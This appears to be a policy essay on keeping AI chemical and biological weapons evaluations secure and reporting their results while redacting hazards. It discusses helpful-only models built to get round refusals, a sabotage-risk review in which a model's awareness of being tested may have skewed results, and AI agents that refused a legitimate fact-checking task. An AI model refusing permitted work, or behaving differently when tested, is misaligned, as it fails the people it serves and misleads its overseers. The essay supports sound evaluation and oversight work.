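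Leaked questions may also teach a model the dangerous ability they were meant to measure. A question alone usually adds little. The risk is greater when the answer key and the expert's reasoning leak with it, and greatest for tests like TroubleshootingBench, for which OpenAI deliberately chose procedures that nobody could find online. A similar test on a dangerous subject could supply the practical knowledge that models lack. Deleting the file would not help once training had finished. The developer would have to retrain the model or try to suppress what it had learned, and neither would affect copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

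### Models made for testing

How much protection an unrestricted model needs depends partly on how researchers made it. If they used well-known methods, a thief could apply the same methods to any similar open-weight model, so stealing this one would matter less. If making it took original research, Shevlane and colleagues think the model may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

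The simplest precaution is to avoid making a helpful-only (unrestricted) version of the model. Refusals do not always lower the ordinary model's score enough to require one. On one of Anthropic's two long virology tasks in 2025, the final versions of the Claude 4 models scored higher than the helpful-only versions. On the other, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 only for a part that the main model had refused. If testers try the ordinary model first, they may need the unrestricted one for fewer questions, and fewer people will need access to it.

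If testers need such a model, outside partners can usually send it prompts over a secure connection instead of receiving a copy. The developer can then watch for misuse and cut off access. This is not possible in classified testing, because officials must run the model on their own network, where the developer cannot see their prompts.

Training also leaves behind intermediate copies of the model, called checkpoints, which may be nearly as capable as the finished model. The developer should list every copy when creating it, name a person responsible for it and delete it when the test ends. Deleting a model is easier to justify than deleting test data, because the developer can usually recreate the model from the original weights and a record of the training. That record then needs the same protection as the model.

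### Speed and outside scrutiny

Each of these rules reduces the chance of a leak but takes time that testers may not have. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a one-week window to test Claude Opus 4.5 for biological risks, and Anthropic reports that this included at least two or three days of red teaming. Spending three days arranging secure access would have used up roughly half the window, and a new expert who needed a clearance would have missed it. Developers can vet people and set up secure systems before a model is ready, or they can delay the release.

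Restrictions can also exclude the people best placed to find mistakes. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. A year earlier, the company had trusted the institute with unprotected models and internal documents. The reason quoted in Stan's report was that the companies are American, which is unrelated to how safely the institute handles data.

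Secrecy can extend to a test's basic design. In August, a White House official announced that the details of voluntary hacking tests were final but did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on faith in institutions and calls for evidence that others can verify.

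Weapons tests differ from other tests because a published question may help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* takes this view and releases material only after domain experts have reviewed it. That risk is a good reason to keep the questions from the public, but a weak reason to keep them from every independent reviewer. On the earlier illustrative figures, adding two reviewers to a team of ten would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 4.9% to 5.8%. Reviewers from outside the company could then check whether the questions were hard enough and the grades fair.

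*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing independent examiners inside the companies, much as federal officials oversee large banks and nuclear power plants. Examiners could read sensitive files where the developer keeps them, so the company would not have to send out copies. To see nuclear secrets, they would also need clearances, so the government would decide who could check its own tests.

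## Reporting results while withholding hazardous detail

Most people who rely on a weapons test see only a public report, usually a system card, and must decide whether to believe the developer's conclusions about its model. To check those conclusions, they would need to know what the testers asked, how they got the model to answer and how they scored the replies. Some of this would also help an attacker, so a developer has good reason to leave it out. But a developer can also use that reason as an excuse to leave out results that make it look bad.

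### Dangerous or merely embarrassing

A developer can withhold at least six kinds of detail, and for each there is a dangerous version and an awkward one.

| Detail | Publishing it is dangerous if | It is merely embarrassing if |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | They defeat safeguards or suggest a promising line of attack | They are so easy that a reassuring score means little |
| Model's replies | They are correct and hard to find elsewhere | They are confident nonsense |
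| Scores | They show attackers which model would help most | They are close to the company's own limit |
| Methods | They explain how testers got round refusals | They show that testers barely tried |
| Threat studied | It names an agent or route that few people have considered | It shows that the company ignored a well-known one |
| Fact of testing | It reveals what a government is secretly worried about | The company dropped a test after a bad result |

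Disclosing that a test was run is seldom dangerous, but a developer can gain a lot by hiding it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of scoring below the company's limit on any one run, just by luck. If the company runs the test five times independently and reports only the lowest score, the chance that the published score is below the limit is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, therefore includes questions about "file-drawer" risks, such as whether the developer also tested earlier versions of the model and didn't report the results.

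The Frontier Model Forum sorts the details of biological tests into three tiers. Developers can normally publish the research question, the general method, the participants' backgrounds, the main findings and the study's limitations. They should share full threat models and detailed methods only with trusted networks, which include government agencies, researchers and other developers. They should share private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model only with those who need the information to protect against the risk. Developers can share a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

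Many of the Forum's experts wanted to publish techniques for getting more out of a model, but there was no consensus, so the brief places these techniques in the middle tier and suggests that developers could still publish the number of hours they spent on them. This is a sensible compromise, since readers can judge from the hours how hard the testers tried, while an attacker would learn almost nothing.

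A harder problem arises when the right tier depends on the result. The Forum notes that researchers who find that a model has crossed a danger threshold may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk, while some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability. Each policy is reasonable by itself, but together they let outsiders infer danger from missing details. Suppose two of a company's ten models have crossed a threshold. The company withholds the details for both and, for commercial reasons, for two of the other eight. An outsider who sees that a model's details are missing can then raise their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 20% to 50%. A developer can avoid this by deciding what to publish before it knows the score, though it may then have to withhold harmless details as well.

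### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most detailed attempt so far to settle what a report on these tests should contain. Its authors consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test is relevant to, with a sample question and answer
- how the test was built and marked
- how the testers drew out the model's abilities, including which safeguards were on
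- the model's scores and their uncertainty
- how people, or some other point of comparison, scored
- what the developer concludes, and what results would have changed its mind

On most criteria, a report gets half a point for meeting a minimum standard and a full point for meeting a fuller one. For the threat, the minimum is to name the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and the abilities that would matter. Full credit also requires explaining why the test is a suitable measure. All of this information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the original paper on the test.

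The standard gives developers two ways to handle sensitive material, one of which is to black out part of a test item. It includes an invented example that omits the pathogen and every laboratory step but still shows the form of the question, roughly how many words are missing from the answer, and how difficult the question was compared with the rest of the test. A reader can tell from this that the model had to write a long procedure instead of recalling a fact.

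Where blacking out isn't enough, the developer can omit the detail without losing marks if it has shown the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about it. A developer that only writes "withheld for security reasons" gets no credit. This is the most useful part of the standard because it penalizes developers that withhold detail without outside review. Its usefulness also depends on how much the statement contains. "We have reviewed the material" would be nearly worthless, but readers have something to rely on if the reviewer describes what they saw and whether it supports the developer's conclusion.

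The standard measures only reporting, so a high mark doesn't mean that a model is safe. A developer could get full marks for accurately describing a badly designed test.

### How published reports have scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from the spring of 2025. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives (such as one set for human graders and another for software), so the paper counted 23. Of these, 16 were met at least in part by at least one report for at least one of its tests, including eight that were met in full. No report met the other seven.

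Single tests did worse than that combined figure, as these examples show.

| Model report | Test | Applicable criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI o3 | Long written questions on biological threats | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |

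These figures call for some caution. All three reports came out before the standard did, so the companies could not have been following it. But Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed more than most, and all three researchers had helped write the standard they were applying. They sent their scores to the companies for comment and settled disagreements among themselves by discussion or, occasionally, a vote. Nobody appears to have scored the 2026 reports in the same way, and Reed and colleagues' impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time.

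Much of the missing information would not have helped an attacker. For example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, they found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts' scores were already public, and including them changes the impression the results give.

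In its o3 report, OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader who relied on the first result would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. OpenAI could not have known which version SecureBio would recommend, because SecureBio published its advice after the o3 report.

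No report met seven of the criteria, and three of these differ in how risky disclosure would be. None of the reports included a sample question, although Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons that readers could not judge without one. Such a question is sensitive, but blacking out the pathogen would solve most of the problem. None fully described how testers had drawn out the model's abilities. Publishing those methods in full would be dangerous, so it is better to have an outside reviewer examine them. None clearly stated what combination of results would have changed the company's conclusion. That information would embarrass a company that later ignored it, but in general terms it is of little use to anyone building a weapon.

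### A system card from 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 devotes about 16 pages to chemical and biological tests. It gives the rubrics that experts used, the version of the model in each group of tests and the score Anthropic would consider notable. On two long virology tasks, for example, the notable score was 0.80 and the model got 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic also acknowledges faults in the tests. It plans to drop a test about evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work.

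After Anthropic updated the software that runs the Virology Capabilities Test, it published the scores of two older models under both versions. Under the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, and publishing them lets readers see that a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between models shows very little.

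The card contains no sample questions from these tests, not even redacted ones, and no extracts from the experts' conversations with the model. It refers readers to earlier system cards for descriptions of three automated tests, and this would earn no credit under the one-document rule. It doesn't explain why one chemist rated the model's help at 0 when two others rated it at 3, beyond the remark that this expert found it a very weak assistant.

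Anthropic explains its secrecy only for the two tasks it ran with Dyno Therapeutics. The sequences and objectives are unpublished, so the model can't have learned the answers in training. That is a good reason, but it has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic may have thought the pathogen tasks needed no explanation, since the danger of publishing them is fairly obvious. It could still have said in a sentence whether it was protecting the public, the test or a supplier's property.

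The evidence that most influences a developer's conclusion can also be the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic decided that the model falls short of its threshold for novel weapons mainly because experts found its ideas unoriginal and its judgement poor. Outsiders can't assess that finding without seeing some of the ideas. Epoch AI, a research group, made a similar complaint about earlier model cards. It thought readers could clearly interpret only the benchmark results, usually because example questions were available. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

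### Making secret results checkable

If the public can't see the evidence, someone else can examine it on the public's behalf. The simplest arrangement is private review by a government institute, but the public usually learns little from it. The institute may tell the developer exactly what is wrong while publicly disclosing only that a test took place.

An independent reviewer who signs an agreement but keeps the right to publish can tell people who never see the full report where its argument is weak. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. The reviewers also wrote that several supporting claims were weak, that the model's awareness of being tested might have undermined the results, and that they would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public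 use for weeks without a major incident. This review was about sabotage, and a review of a weapons test would need independent virologists or chemists, who are harder to find.

Reviewers of this kind can also assess the redactions. METR (2025) did so for an earlier pilot report and found that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. Readers can learn from such a review whether the hidden text would change their conclusions.

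Without such a check, readers of a redacted public report must rely on the company's judgement of what to cut. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on its protections against CBRN misuse, is a redacted version of a longer internal document. Anthropic says the full version has more detail on proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that it was still refining. Only the second of these is hazardous, and readers can't tell which reason applies to a particular cut. Labelling each cut with its reason would solve this and take almost no extra work.

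In August 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review its draft risk report, an odd substitute for an outside reviewer. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and was asked whether the report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. In its review, it wrote that Anthropic had cut the whole account of an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, and that a more abstract version could have been published. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair but still left the incident out, though the public at least learned that the omission mattered. A company's own model is hardly independent, as the review acknowledged, and the trust that can order an outside audit of these reports had not asked for one.

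Another option is to publish only total scores on a private test run by an outside organization. SecureBio gives developers only summary statistics so that they can't train a model on particular questions, and it keeps a second set of questions that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the shared set than on the hidden one, the shared set has probably leaked. Developers may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information before it publishes, but they can't hide poor results, and SecureBio promises to say whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

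SecureBio's public report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is an example. It disclosed that SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content turned off. The model exceeded every human expert score on the tests of knowledge, while its results on practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. Readers still have to trust that the questions are good, but they get a figure that the developer did not produce and that they can compare across companies.

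*Evaluation Cards* also mentions cryptographic commitments. Before testing, a developer writes its predictions and danger thresholds in a file and runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. The developer publishes the string and keeps the file secret. Later it shows the file to a reviewer, who runs the same function and checks that the strings match. Changing even one character would give a different string, so a match proves that the developer didn't change its thresholds after seeing the scores.

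If the file contained only a threshold between 0 and 100, an outsider could hash all 101 whole numbers and see which one matched, so the developer has to add a long random sequence to the file. The developer could also commit to several thresholds and later reveal only the convenient one, so the reviewer needs a list of every hash it published. Even done properly, a commitment proves only that the file is unchanged, not that the threshold was sensible.

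### What the law lets developers redact

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts information must describe the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

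The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a full model report, redacted only where national security law requires it. They publish only a summary, where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

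The main difference is that a regulator in Europe routinely receives the full version, while in California the developer generally keeps it and officials would have to ask for it. California does more for ordinary readers, who are entitled to some explanation of what is missing. The two approaches would work well together, and large companies often have to follow both. Anthropic, for example, says in its Mythos 5.1 card that it has to satisfy both.

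Neither allows a company to cut a result because it is embarrassing, but both protect commercial secrets, and a company could claim that many embarrassing facts are commercial secrets. One of Anthropic's reasons in 2025, "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement", is not on California's list, though a company might avoid the problem by leaving such analyses out of the documents the law covers. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly required transparency about these risks and seldom prescribed technical measures. If so, the rules on redaction matter a great deal, because loose exceptions would let companies disclose very little.

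### The dispute over secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for nuclear weapons, where the Frontier Model Forum holds material back until domain experts have reviewed it. Publication is irreversible, so when in doubt it seems wiser to withhold a detail, which the developer can still release later. But waiting has a drawback, because developers cite test results to justify releasing a model now, and evidence that arrives a year later can't help anyone challenge that decision.

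Advocates of openness point to industries that controlled the evidence about their own products. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. The comparison is imperfect because the Vioxx data could not have helped anyone hurt people, but it applies well to details such as sample sizes, human baselines and abandoned tests, which are just as harmless.

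Some critics doubt that published results show much, even when they are well reported. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of the field that is mostly about what biosecurity tests measure and how far this is from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, admires the people who do this work and isn't complaining about secrecy. But if experts can't agree on what the public tests mean, developers have less excuse for asking readers to trust private ones. Turner also ran into an unexpected obstacle when he used AI agents to check the facts in his review. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, so he finished the job by hand.

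The Nuclear Threat Initiative's working group on biological evaluations is trying to improve the tests without exchanging anything dangerous (NTI, 2026). It starts from the finding that published tests vary in whether they measure what they are meant to and whether their scores are reliable across runs and graders. Members will not exchange test questions, evaluation data or advice on laboratory problems. They can probably still make a lot of progress, since a statistician can study how closely graders agree without knowing what they were grading. But somebody will eventually have to read the questions about pathogens to judge whether they test the right skill.

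The American government has taken secrecy further than most developers. Its framework for voluntary reviews of new models relies on classified benchmarks for hacking ability, and The Next Web reported that the threshold for deciding which models the framework covers is also classified. The framework itself is not classified, but in August 2026 officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish it. One official explained that the government does not have to broadcast something to everyone just because it is unclassified. Semafor reported that officials nevertheless told companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

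The government has good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them and attackers could learn what worries officials. But an attacker would probably gain little from knowing who reviews a model, how long reviewers have or what happens if they object. Semafor reported industry fears that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for reviews they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A government can answer that criticism by publishing the review procedure while keeping the benchmarks classified.
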